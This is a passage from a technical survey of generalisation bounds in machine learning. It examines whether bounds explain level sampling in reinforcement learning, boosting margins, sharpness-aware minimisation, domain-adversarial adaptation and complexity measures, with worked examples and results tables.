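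Garcin and colleagues argue that value-loss sampling also reduces the information. Suppose two levels have similar opening screens, but the agent will score 10 on one and 4 on the other. If it can't tell them apart, its best prediction is 7, which is off by 3 on each level. It can predict both scores exactly only by recognising the levels, perhaps from their backgrounds. An accurate prediction therefore suggests that the agent may have memorised the level, and value-loss sampling then selects that level less often.

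The classifier recognised the level 49% of the time under uniform sampling, 34% under value-loss sampling and 23% under direct minimisation. The generalisation gap was also largest under uniform sampling and smallest under direct minimisation. *DRED* (Garcin, Doran and colleagues, 2024), the revised paper, reports slightly different accuracies, along with full scores. The scores below are averages over the 16 games, as a percentage of the test score under uniform sampling.

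| Sampling rule | Level recognised | Estimated information (nats) | Training score | Test score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 49% | 3.31 | 153 | 100 | 53 |
| Value loss mixed with uniform | 39% | 2.84 | 171 | 125 | 46 |
| Value loss | 35% | 2.61 | 170 | 130 | 40 |
| Value loss mixed with direct minimisation | 34% | 2.60 | 171 | 131 | 40 |
| Direct minimisation | 19% | 2.00 | 113 | 97 | 16 |

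Across all games and sampling rules, the rank correlation between the estimated information and the gap was 0.50. So in a random pair of these results, the one with more estimated information has the larger gap about 75% of the time. Some of this agreement may come from differences between games rather than from the sampling rule.

The results for single games are a better test of the intervention. Value-loss sampling lowered the estimated information in 11 of the 16 games, and the gap fell in 10 of those. In Bigfish, the classifier's accuracy dropped from 67% to 17%, the gap shrank from 6.3 points to 2.1, and the test score rose from 4.2 to 11.5. Some Bigfish levels have distinctive backgrounds, from which an agent can learn where the fish will appear.

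In the other five games, the estimated information rose, but the gap fell slightly in four and hardly grew in the fifth. In Maze, one of the five, the agent sees the whole maze on every screen and needs the layout to solve it, so no sampling rule made the levels hard to recognise. The changes in the gap were small, but they suggest that value-loss sampling doesn't work only by reducing this information.

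The evidence for the proposed mechanism is also weak. If accurate score predictions are a sign of memorising, the information should be high where the value loss is low. The rank correlation between information and value loss was −0.28 in the first version of the paper and only −0.11 in the revision.

Another explanation is that the agent can learn more from some levels than from others. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) cites later work that scores a level by p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. The score is highest for levels the agent solves half the time, and zero for those it always or never solves. Two common scoring rules, one based on value loss, correlated poorly with this score, and choosing levels by it often worked better.

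### The smallest gap and the best agent

Direct minimisation follows the bound most closely. It reduced the gap by more than two thirds, but mainly by lowering the training score from 153 to 113. The test score was 97, no better than with uniform sampling. The most useful rule was value-loss sampling, which Jiang and collaborators had found without the bound. The bound added a possible explanation for that rule and a quantity to measure.

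The bound limits the gap, not the test error, so this result doesn't contradict it. Xu and Raginsky point out that an algorithm generally can't minimise the training error and the gap at once. Garcin and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which all the information in the training data is destroyed, for instance by replacing every screen and reward with random noise. The agent could then learn nothing about its training levels. It would play as badly on them as on new levels, so the expected gap would be zero.

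It is difficult for an agent to keep the information it needs from its training levels, such as how far it can jump, while discarding what applies to only one level. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore measures several kinds of information separately, including information about which level the agent is in, the expected score, and how the environment responds to actions.

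### What the classifier measures

The term I in Bertran and colleagues' bound is the information that the whole policy contains about the set of training levels. The classifier instead estimates how well the agent's internal activity reveals which of those levels it is currently playing. That quantity can't exceed ln 200, or 5.3 nats. If it could replace I in the formula, no agent trained on 200 levels could have a gap above 0.23 × C, however much it had memorised.

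A simple game shows that this is false. Each level has a different picture and 1,000 doors, and the picture gives no clue to which door is right. The right door scores 1 and any other scores −1, so C is 2. An agent that memorises the right door for each of 200 training pictures scores 1 on those levels and almost always −1 on new ones. Its gap is nearly 2, but putting 5.3 nats into the formula gives a limit of 0.46. The memorised list actually contains at least 200 × ln 1,000 ≈ 1,380 nats of information about the training levels. With that figure the limit is at least 7.4, which is correct but vacuous.

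The bound gave a reason to measure the classifier's accuracy, but it doesn't prove that a lower accuracy means a smaller generalisation gap. The evidence that the two are related comes from the Procgen experiments.

Even as a measure of level recognition, a classifier gives only an estimate. Garcin and colleagues calculate it as

ln 200 + average of ln(probability the classifier gives to the true level)

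Apart from sampling error, an estimate from a classifier can't be higher than the true information, and a poor classifier makes it too low. The classifier here was linear, so it could miss a level's identity if the network had stored it in a more complicated form. A guarantee would need an upper limit on the information, but a classifier gives a lower limit. *Estimating mutual information in high dimensions via classification error* (2016) warns that a standard lower limit calculated from a classifier's error rate may be far too low.

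More elaborate estimators have similar problems. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) found that existing lower limits based on neural networks have high bias or high variance when the information is large. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester, 2018) proved that, without assumptions about the distribution, any lower limit that is calculated from N samples and holds with high confidence can't exceed the order of ln N. For a million samples, ln N is 13.8, far below the 1,380 nats in the game with the doors.

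A rough estimate of the gap may be enough to compare training methods. Garcin and colleagues point out that their estimate varies less than the measured gap and doesn't require held-out levels. But they could recommend it as a substitute only because they had also measured the gap on new levels and could compare the two. Someone working with a different kind of agent would have to repeat that comparison.

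### Generating more levels

The bound also falls as the number of training levels n rises, which suggests generating more of them. The bound assumes that the training levels are drawn independently from the same distribution as the levels the agent will face later, so any added levels have to be drawn the same way.

Garcin and colleagues proposed such a method in 2023 under the name SSED, and renamed it DRED (data-regularised environment design) in the revision. DRED uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each level into a short list of numbers and learns to rebuild the level from them. It creates a new level by blending the lists of two training levels and decoding the result. It keeps a generated level only if the agent has solved it at least once and the value loss on it is high enough. The agent trains on a mixture of original and generated levels, with few generated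 ones at the start.

The experiment tested the method in Minigrid, a simple navigation game, because Procgen doesn't allow direct control over a level's content. The agent sees only nearby tiles and has to find a goal by following moss and avoiding lava. There were 512 original levels, 2,048 held-out levels of the same kind, and 216 levels with nine times the area.

| Training levels | Score, 512 original levels | Score, held-out levels | Gap | Held-out levels solved | Large levels solved |
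|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals, uniform sampling | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 77% | 13% |
| Originals, value-loss sampling | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 79% | 10% |
| DRED with the autoencoder | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 95% | 46% |
| DRED with random edits to levels | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.14 | 89% | 34% |
| Randomly generated | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 49% | 16% |
| ACCEL | 0.27 | 0.29 | −0.02 | 36% | 6% |

DRED's score on held-out levels was 1.2 times that of the best method outside the DRED family. The first version of the paper reported a ratio of 1.25, based on three training runs per method instead of five and only 200 held-out levels.

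ACCEL, an earlier method, repeatedly edits the levels on which its agent still has the most to learn, without trying to keep them similar to the originals. It had one of the smallest gaps in the table but also the lowest held-out score. The ACCEL agent had not trained on the 512 originals, so they were as new to it as the held-out levels, and there was no reason for its scores on the two sets to differ. It had learned a different task, averaging about 0.93 on the levels it trained on and 0.27 on the originals. Garcin and colleagues call this difference the shift gap, and for DRED with the autoencoder it was zero.

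The same problem can occur without generated levels. In the Procgen game Miner, adding training levels under uniform sampling reduced the gap by raising the test score. Under value-loss sampling, adding levels also reduced the gap, but by lowering the score on the training levels. The agent was playing an unrepresentative selection of levels and became better at those than at the full set.

Garcin and colleagues attribute DRED's success to having more levels and less information about each one. Their Minigrid comparisons of scores, gaps and distributions can't separate these two effects. The autoencoder's advantage over random edits suggests that how closely the new levels resemble the originals also matters. The bound assumes this resemblance, so it has no term for it.

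## Training methods derived from bounds, and what explains their success

Garcin and colleagues used a bound mainly to explain a sampling rule that already worked. Other researchers have designed new training methods to reduce particular terms in a bound. Such a method may lower the test error for a reason other than the one the bound suggests. Researchers have tested whether the bound explains the improvement for boosting, sharpness-aware minimisation and domain adaptation.

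### Boosting and margins

Boosting combines many weak classifiers into a strong one. Its best-known version, AdaBoost, by Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire, first trains a simple classifier, such as a small decision tree. It then gives more weight to the examples that this classifier got wrong, trains another classifier on the reweighted examples, and repeats these steps. The final classifier is a weighted vote of all the simple ones.

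An early bound by Freund and Schapire limits the gap to the order of √(Td/n), where T is the number of trees, d is the VC dimension of the class of trees and n is the number of training examples. The bound grows with T, so one would expect more trees to overfit more. In *Boosting the Margin*, Schapire, Freund and colleagues (1998) report the opposite in an experiment on letter recognition. Five trees were enough to bring the training error to zero, and their vote had a test error of 8.4%. With 1,000 trees, which had more than two million nodes in total, the test error was 3.1%.

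They explained this with margins. The margin of a vote is the share of the votes for the right label minus the largest share for any wrong label. If trees with 75% of the votes answer "cat" for a photograph of a cat and the rest answer "no cat", the margin is 0.5. Their bound holds with high probability for every positive θ:

pop(f) ≤ share of training examples with margin θ or less + a term of order √( d / nθ² )

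It has the same form as the later bound for networks by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, and it does not include the number of trees.

The proof compares the full vote with a small panel of trees, picked at random in proportion to their weight in the vote. A panel of 25 trees is wrong 0.3% of the time at a margin of 0.5, and 31% of the time at a margin of 0.1. So if most margins are large, the vote behaves almost like a small panel, and there are few enough small panels for a union bound to work.

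The margins also improved. After five trees, 7.7% of the training examples had a margin below 0.5, and after 100 trees none did. Schapire and colleagues considered their bounds too loose for numerical predictions but thought they explained the shape of the error curves.

### Larger margins, worse test error

If large margins lower the test error, an algorithm that makes them even larger should lower it further. In *Prediction Games and Arcing Algorithms*, Breiman (1999) proved a sharper bound based on the smallest margin in the training set and described arc-gv, an algorithm that maximises this margin.

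The two algorithms differ only in how many votes they give each tree. Let γ be the weighted share of examples that a tree gets right minus the share it gets wrong, and let μ be the smallest margin of the vote so far. Then:

AdaBoost's votes = ½ ln( (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) )

arc-gv's votes = AdaBoost's votes − ½ ln( (1 + μ)/(1 − μ) )

If a tree has γ = 0.6 and the smallest margin already reached is μ = 0.5, AdaBoost gives the tree a voting weight of 0.69 and arc-gv gives it 0.14. Under arc-gv, a tree has much influence only if its γ is well above μ.

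Arc-gv produced larger margins than AdaBoost but usually had a higher test error. Breiman concluded that the margin explanation "is not complete". Reyzin and Schapire (2006), in *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity*, repeated his experiment with 500 trees of 16 leaves each and got the same result. Each table cell gives AdaBoost's figure, then arc-gv's.

| Dataset | Test error (%) | Smallest margin | Average tree depth |
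|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 2.46 / 3.04 | 0.61 / 0.64 | 7.86 / 9.71 |
| Ionosphere | 3.46 / 7.69 | 0.77 / 0.97 | 7.23 / 8.89 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 0.96 / 1.76 | 0.88 / 0.95 | 7.41 / 7.47 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 2.04 / 2.38 | 0.49 / 0.53 | 6.70 / 7.39 |
| Splice (DNA) | 3.18 / 3.45 | 0.42 / 0.46 | 6.67 / 7.12 |

Reyzin and Schapire pointed to the other quantity in the bound, the complexity d of the base classifiers. Breiman had tried to hold d constant by giving every tree the same number of leaves, but arc-gv's trees were deeper. Many more tree shapes are possible when the depth is less restricted, so d may have been larger for arc-gv. Its individual trees also overfitted more, with generalisation gaps 0.1 to 1.0 points larger than AdaBoost's.

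They then used decision stumps, which are trees with a single test and all have about the same complexity. AdaBoost still had the lower test error on four of the five datasets, though the differences were small. Arc-gv's smallest margin was larger than AdaBoost's on three datasets, but its average margin was much lower on all five (0.07 compared with 0.27 for breast cancer). The bound of Schapire and colleagues depends on the whole distribution of margins, so it gives no reason to expect arc-gv to do better here.

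This defence shows that the experiments are consistent with the bound, but not that the bound accounts for the size of the effect. On the digits 1 and 7, arc-gv's trees were less than 1% deeper than AdaBoost's, but its test error was 83% higher. The bound is too loose for us to calculate how much extra margin would compensate for a given increase in depth. Wang, Sugiyama and colleagues (2011) later proved a sharper bound than Breiman's, using a different summary of the margins, and concluded that the smallest margin may not be crucial. Other experimenters have improved the whole distribution of margins at a fixed complexity without lowering the test error.

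### From a PAC-Bayes bound to sharpness-aware minimisation

A minimum of the training loss is flat if the loss stays low when the weights move a short way in any direction, and sharp if it rises steeply in some directions. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) gives the common argument that flat minima are preferable because their weights need less precision, so the network has a shorter description. PAC-Bayes bounds also favour flat minima.

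Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, turned such a bound into a training method, SAM. They began with a PAC-Bayes bound for a network with normally distributed noise on each of its k weights:

average pop(w + noise) ≤ average train(w + noise) + penalty

The penalty grows with the length ‖w‖ of the trained weights w relative to the noise. This bound applies to the noisy network, so extending it to the network without noise took two further steps.

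On the left-hand side, they assumed that noise does not lower the population error. They expect this to be true at the end of training but not for every setting of the weights. On the right-hand side, they replaced the average over the noise with a maximum. Noise with standard deviation σ on k weights almost always has a total length close to σ√k. If the radius ρ is slightly larger than this, the average training loss can exceed the highest loss within distance ρ of w by only a small correction. This gives

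pop(w) ≤ highest train(w + ε) over all ε of length at most ρ + h(‖w‖²/ρ²)

where h is an increasing function. Because h depends heavily on details of the proof, they replaced it with ordinary weight decay, c × ‖w‖², where the engineer chooses c. SAM minimises the highest nearby training loss plus this penalty.

The bound is vacuous for practical networks. For the cat classifier, with 5 million weights and 50,000 photographs, the formula of Foret and colleagues exceeds 1 once the length of the whole weight vector is more than about 0.2ρ. At their default radius of ρ = 0.05, that limit is about 0.01.

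Replacing the average with the maximum also makes a large difference. Suppose the loss rises in only one of the 5 million directions, in proportion to the squared distance. The worst perturbation puts its whole length into that direction, while random noise spreads over all of them. The maximum rise is then 5 million times the average.

### The two-step update

Finding the exact maximum would take too long, so SAM approximates it with one step uphill. For each batch of training examples, it does the following:

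1. Calculate the gradient g of the loss at w, and move a distance ρ uphill to w′ = w + ρ × g/‖g‖.
2. Calculate the gradient at w′, go back to w, and take an ordinary downhill step using the gradient from w′.

For example, suppose a network has a single weight w, and its loss is 5w² in a steep valley and 0.5w² in a flat one. With w = 0.01, ρ = 0.05 and a learning rate of 0.1, SAM first moves uphill to 0.06 in both valleys. The gradient there is 0.6 in the steep valley and 0.06 in the flat one. Applying these gradients to the original weight moves it to −0.05 in the steep valley, overshooting the bottom, and to 0.004 in the flat one, which is still close to the bottom. Ordinary gradient descent would have moved the weight to 0 in the steep valley and 0.009 in the flat one.

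Each update needs two gradients, which roughly doubles the computation needed for training. In the CIFAR experiments, Foret and colleagues compensated by running ordinary training for up to twice as many passes. The ImageNet rows below give the best result from runs of 100, 200 and 400 passes.

| Network and dataset | Test error without SAM | Test error with SAM |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 2.2% | 1.6% |
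| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 16.1% | 12.8% |
| PyramidNet with ShakeDrop, CIFAR-100 | 10.6% | 10.3% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 22.3% | 20.9% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 20.3% | 18.4% |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 with 60% of training labels randomly changed | 51.8% | 9.5% |

SAM also found flatter minima. In a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the maximum curvature of the loss was about 24 after ordinary training and 1.0 after SAM. The method lowered both sharpness and test error, as intended, but it was still unclear whether the lower sharpness caused the lower test error.

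### Why the bound does not explain SAM

The derivation uses a single uphill step calculated from the whole training set. In practice, SAM calculates a separate step for each batch, or for each part of a batch when several processors share the work. Foret and colleagues noticed that calculating each step from fewer examples gave better results.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022), in *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with three kinds of perturbation. Random noise, which the original PAC-Bayes bound uses, and an uphill step calculated from the whole training set, which matches the final bound, hardly improved on ordinary training. Only uphill steps calculated from groups of 128 examples improved the test error substantially.

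If a lower bound meant a lower test error, random noise should have worked best and groups of 128 worst, which is the opposite of the observed order. Random noise gives the smallest value of the bound's right-hand side, and separate moves give a larger value than a shared move. For example, suppose moving a weight to the right raises the loss on one photograph by 1 and lowers the loss on another by 1, and moving it to the left does the reverse. No shared move raises the average loss, but if each photograph gets its own worst move, both losses rise by 1.

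Flatter minima can also generalise worse. In one set of experiments, SAM with batches of 1,024 examples reached a flatter minimum than ordinary training with batches of 128, but its test error was higher, at 6.80% compared with 6.17% on CIFAR-10 and 28.31% compared with 25.06% on CIFAR-100. When both methods used the same batch size, SAM had lower sharpness and lower test error.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion ruled out two other explanations for the advantage of small groups. A single uphill step finds the maximum less accurately for large groups, but taking ten steps instead didn't improve the test error. Batch normalisation, which rescales a network's activity using averages over a batch, sometimes works better with small groups, but SAM also helped networks without batch normalisation.

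They think SAM instead changes which of the many solutions with zero training error the network reaches. They proved this for a simple model in which each coefficient is built from the squares of two weights. In this model, gradient descent from small starting weights favours solutions with few large coefficients, which generalise well if the true relationship involves few inputs. SAM has the same effect as starting from smaller weights. The effect is much stronger if each example gets its own uphill step, because the exponent that shrinks the starting weights is then about n times larger, where n is the number of training examples.

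The proof doesn't cover deep networks, but some experiments fit the idea. Switching an ordinary training run to SAM for only the last 10% of its passes clearly lowered the test error. Networks trained with SAM can still memorise wrong labels. When 60% of the labels were randomised, they eventually began to do so, and their test error rose. The large improvement that Foret and colleagues reported for noisy labels therefore depends on stopping training early enough.

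### Sharpness in modern networks

Another problem with sharpness, which Laurent Dinh and collaborators pointed out in 2017, is that rescaling a network's weights can make it much sharper without changing any of its predictions. For example, a network with two weights a and b outputs a × b × x, and the correct output is x. The settings a = 1, b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 give the same function, but the total curvature of the loss (ab − 1)² is 4 in the first case and about 200 in the second. The same rescaling works in ReLU networks.

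Adaptive sharpness avoids this by letting each weight move in proportion to its size. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) tested whether adaptive sharpness predicts test error. In the table, a positive rank correlation means flatter networks tended to have lower test error.

| Networks | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
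| Vision transformers trained on ImageNet | 56 | Correlation near zero or negative |
| CLIP, an image and text model, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 72 | No useful prediction on ImageNet; flatter networks did worse on several altered versions of it |
| BERT, a language model, fine-tuned to compare sentences | 50 | Correlation no higher than 0.04 |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Up to 200 | 0.30 or −0.36, depending on the measure |
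| Vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | Up to 200 | No strong positive correlation; −0.68 by one measure |

Among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation, sharpness predicted test error, but it did not when Andriushchenko and colleagues compared all the networks together.

"A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization" found that sharpness mostly tracked the learning rate, with higher learning rates leading to flatter minima. A high learning rate can help a ResNet trained from scratch, but in fine-tuning it can damage features the model learned from a much larger dataset, so the flatter fine-tuned networks did worse on unusual images.

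The right measure of sharpness also depends on the data. In a simple model with a coefficient for each input, one version of adaptive sharpness equals the sum of the coefficients' sizes, and another equals the largest size. The sum is a good guide to generalisation if only a few inputs matter, and the largest size is better if they all matter about equally, but nobody knows which version would suit photographs.

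These correlations cast doubt on the idea that engineers could choose between trained networks by measuring their sharpness. They don't affect the evidence for SAM's accuracy gains, which comes from training the same network with and without SAM.

### Flat networks that memorise

In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) asked whether the flattest network that fits the training data always generalises. Their inputs were lists of +1s and −1s, and the label was the product of the first two entries. They compared four kinds of two-layer ReLU network trained with a version of SAM that treats each example separately.

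| Network | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Did SAM's solution generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| No bias terms | Yes | Yes |
| With bias terms | No | No |
| Simplified batch normalisation | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

A bias term, which is a constant added to a hidden unit's input, lets the network give each training example its own unit that is active for that example and almost no other input. With 30 entries per input there are about 1.07 billion possible inputs, and a network that memorises 100 of them this way outputs zero for all the rest. This network still has the lowest possible sharpness. When the training error is zero, the total curvature depends only on how sensitive the outputs for the training examples are to the weights, so it doesn't measure how the network performs on other inputs.

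Without bias terms, flatness does guarantee generalisation. Wen and colleagues proved that the error of the flattest solutions falls roughly as d/n, where d is the number of entries per input. In the fourth row, some of the flattest networks with layer normalisation memorise, but SAM found one that generalises. Low sharpness can't explain why SAM found that one, because the memorising networks are just as flat.

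The architectures and data are artificial, so we cannot tell from the table which row a practical image classifier resembles. The table does show that even a small change in architecture can determine whether flatness is enough.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

*Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) studies convex problems, in which the loss has no separate valleys. It proves that SAM can end at a sharp minimum and can generalise worse than ordinary gradient descent. A related method that does reach a flat minimum can also generalise worse. The examples are specially constructed, but they rule out a theorem that SAM always generalises at least as well as ordinary training.

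Researchers still derive variants of SAM from similar bounds. *Explicit Eigenvalue Regularization Improves Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) proves a bound that contains the curvature in the steepest direction, using the same assumption about noise as Foret and colleagues. The bound also contains the term C × k³σ³/6, where C limits how quickly the curvature can change. For 5 million weights and noise with a total length of about 1, k³σ³ is roughly 11 billion, so the bound is vacuous at that noise level unless C is tiny.

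Researchers can separate flatness from generalisation by studying grokking, in which a network first memorises its training data and begins to generalise only much later. Ting Han and collaborators concluded in 2025 that flatness is necessary for the network to begin generalising, but *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) found that networks could generalise without becoming flat. It also found that SAM could make generalisation begin significantly earlier but could not reliably cause it.

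The 2026 paper also constructs a two-layer network in which a solution that memorises and one that generalises are equally flat. With enough training data, the solution that generalises has smaller weights, because it reuses the same structure for many examples. The 2017 thesis *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* had already noted that sharpness controls only one of the two terms in a PAC-Bayes bound and needs to be balanced against another measure, such as the size of the weights.

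*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) proposes judging sharpness by the complexity of the function the network has learned. On this view, a complicated task may require a sharper minimum. SAM remains a useful training method, but nobody can fully explain why it works.

### Domain adaptation

Suppose the makers of the cat classifier have labels for their daytime photographs but not for their many night photographs, and users will upload both kinds. The daytime photographs are the source domain and the night ones are the target domain.

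Shai Ben-David and collaborators proved a bound for this situation. Leaving out the terms for sampling error, it is

target error ≤ source error + distance between the domains + λ

The distance compares how often two classifiers disagree in each domain, and takes the largest difference over all pairs in the hypothesis class. The last term, λ, is the lowest total error on both domains that a single classifier in the class can reach.

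The proof uses that best classifier, h*. On night photographs, the trained classifier can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement at night exceeds the daytime rate by at most the distance. In the daytime, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The trained classifier's error at night is therefore at most the sum of its daytime (source) error, the distance and λ, which is the sum of h*'s daytime and night errors.

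Yaroslav Ganin and collaborators based a training method, the domain-adversarial neural network, on this bound. Shared layers turn each photograph into a list of features, a classifier predicts the label from the features, and a discriminator predicts from them whether the photograph is from the source or the target. The discriminator learns to tell the domains apart. The training program reverses the sign of the discriminator's gradient before passing it back to the shared layers, so they learn features that make the domains harder to distinguish.

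If even a good discriminator does no better than chance, the features have nearly the same distribution in both domains, and the distance is small. Training the classifier on labelled source photographs keeps the source error low. The method therefore reduces the first two terms of the bound, but it does not account for λ, which nobody can measure without labels from the target domain.

The approach has worked in many applications, including video analysis and speech recognition. But Ganin and collaborators reported that it failed to adapt a model from handwritten digits (MNIST) to photographs of house numbers (SVHN).

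### When the first two terms vanish

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, show how the method can fail completely, using an example whose inputs are single numbers. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0 and are labelled 1 if they are above −0.5. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2 and are labelled 1 if they are below 1.5. A classifier that outputs 1 only between −0.5 and 1.5 is correct on both domains, so λ is zero.

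Now suppose the shared layers add 1 to every source input and subtract 1 from every target input. The inputs from both domains are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so no discriminator can tell the domains apart. But the source input −0.2, with label 1, and the target input 1.8, with label 0, both become 0.8. The source and target labels are opposite across the whole interval, so a classifier with no source errors is wrong on every target input.

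The bound still holds because λ, the term the method left out, rose from 0 to 1 when training changed the features. Training could instead have led the shared layers to map each target input x to 2 − x. The domains would then match just as well, and the classifier would make no target errors. The source error and the distance are zero in both cases, so minimising only these two terms does not favour either mapping.

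*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives another example. The source inputs fill the upper left and lower right quarters of a square, and the target inputs fill the other two quarters. Keeping only the horizontal position makes the domains identical. But if the label depends on the vertical position, a rule that works for the source gives the wrong answer for the target.

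Matching the domains also causes errors when label frequencies differ between them. Suppose half of the daytime photographs contain cats, but only 10% of the night photographs do. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, the classifier predicts "cat" equally often in both, so its error rates on the two domains must add up to at least 40 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues prove a lower bound of this kind that also covers imperfect matching, though it is often well below the true error.

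They also trained Ganin and collaborators' network to transfer between three sets of digits in which the ten digits occur with different frequencies. Accuracy on the target set rose quickly, within about ten iterations, then gradually fell while accuracy on the source training set kept improving. This fits their lower limit, although the experiment does not show that the difference in digit frequencies caused the fall.

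Zhao and colleagues propose a bound that replaces λ with the difference between the two domains' labelling rules. This makes the missing assumption easier to understand, but measuring the difference still requires target labels. A few labels would often be enough to catch a serious failure. With 100 labelled night photographs, the Hoeffding margin is about 12 percentage points, which would easily separate the features that give no target errors from the ones that give only errors.

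## Testing whether quantities taken from bounds track the real gap

SAM and domain-adversarial training were each based on a single bound. Other researchers have tested dozens of quantities from bounds together. These quantities, called complexity measures, are numbers computed from a trained network, such as a norm or its sharpness, that are supposed to rise and fall with the gap. To test them, the researchers trained thousands of networks and checked whether networks with higher values also had larger gaps.

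A bound can be far too high and still rank networks correctly. Suppose three networks have gaps of 3, 5 and 8 percentage points, and a bound gives 300, 500 and 800. Every value is vacuous, but the order is correct. Multiplying a bound by a constant doesn't change the order, so the loose constants in many proofs don't affect the ranking. The proofs still don't guarantee a correct ranking, because a bound can be looser for some networks than for others.

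### A rank correlation for four networks

Here are four invented networks:

| Network | Layers | Learning rate | Gap (points) | Complexity measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | High | 4 | 30 |
| B | 8 | Low | 6 | 20 |
| C | 2 | High | 9 | 80 |
| D | 2 | Low | 12 | 50 |

Kendall's rank correlation, τ, compares the networks in pairs. The measure is right about a pair if the network with the higher value also has the larger gap. Then:

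τ = (right pairs − wrong pairs) / all pairs

Of the six pairs, the measure correctly orders the four that compare an 8-layer network with a 2-layer one, and incorrectly orders A–B and C–D, so τ = (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. τ ranges from −1 to 1, and is about zero for a measure unrelated to the gap.

The measure's score is positive even though it tracks only depth. We can see this by comparing only networks that differ in a single setting. The measure is always right when only the depth changes (A–C and B–D), which gives a score of 1, and always wrong when only the learning rate changes (A–B and C–D), which gives −1. The average over the two settings is zero.

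*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) introduced this one-setting average because of such cases. For the networks in that paper, a measure that used the depth and was otherwise random would have scored 0.36 on all pairs but only 0.11 on the one-setting average.

### Forty measures on 10,000 networks

Jiang and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, varying seven settings: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width. Three values for each setting gave 3⁷ = 2,187 networks. Repeated runs and a further set trained on photographs of house numbers (SVHN) brought the total to more than 10,000. They stopped training each network when its training loss reached 0.01. If they had stopped after a fixed number of steps, some networks would have fitted the training data more closely than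 others, and the training loss alone could have predicted much of the gap.

They tested about 40 measures. The table gives the scores of some of them on CIFAR-10, including the separate scores for depth and dropout.

| Measure | All pairs | One-setting average | Depth only | Dropout only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | −0.18 | −0.15 | −0.91 | 0.00 |
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.54 | −0.43 | −0.91 | −0.76 |
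| Distance from starting weights | −0.26 | −0.34 | 0.53 | −0.83 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.55 | −0.08 |
| Worst-case sharpness bound | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.82 | −0.36 |
| Worst-case sharpness relative to weight size | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.15 |
| Variation between gradients at the end of training | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| True gap with random errors of about 2 points | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.66 |

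The spectral-norm bound, which resembles the one by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, scored negative on all seven settings. Its score of −0.91 for depth means it put about 95% of the pairs of networks that differed in depth in the wrong order. Each extra layer multiplies the bound, but the deeper networks had smaller gaps. Dropout also reduced the gap while making the norms larger.

The sharpness measures did best. On the one-setting average, one of them scored higher than the true gap with random errors added. The differences between gaps in that average are often small enough for an error of 2 points to reverse them.

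A tighter bound did not always give a better ranking. The worst-case sharpness bound ranked the networks better than the corresponding PAC-Bayes bound, which averages over random noise and is always lower. The measure with the best scores was only one part of a bound, the inverse of the largest perturbation that the network tolerates, measured relative to the size of its weights. The complete bound did no better than the standard ones.

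Jiang and colleagues studied only small networks and two image datasets. Later tests of adaptive sharpness on transformers found correlations near zero or negative, so the ranking of the measures may not hold for other architectures.

### From average success to success in every setting

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected to the averaging because it can hide complete failures. They argued that the predictions of a theory that explains generalisation should hold throughout the range of conditions it is meant to cover, so they scored each measure by its worst result. In the example with four networks, the measure gets the direction wrong in 0% of the depth comparisons and 100% of the learning-rate comparisons, so its average error is 50% and its worst is 100%.

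Dziugaite and colleagues trained 10,000 networks, using 1,000 combinations of learning rate, depth, width, dataset and training set size with ten random seeds each. They compared pairs of combinations that differed in only one setting, testing 24 measures on all 100 pairs of seeds in each comparison. They discarded pairs whose gaps were too close to tell apart with 10,000 test images, since random error could determine their order.

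Every measure failed completely somewhere. For each of the 24, there was at least one comparison in which it predicted the wrong direction for every pair of seeds that remained. The results depended on which setting changed:

- **Training set size.** Most measures correctly fell as the data grew. Some products of layer norms rose instead, mainly in shallow, narrow networks, which is the fault that Nagarajan and Kolter had found.
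- **Depth.** Many measures failed in most comparisons. A PAC-Bayes measure that scales the noise to the size of each weight did well when the depth rose from three blocks of layers to four, but failed completely from four to five. Nearly all its failures were on CIFAR-10.
- **Width.** The gap hardly changed, so only 328 of 4,000 comparisons were left after the noisy ones had gone. All the measures failed in some of these.
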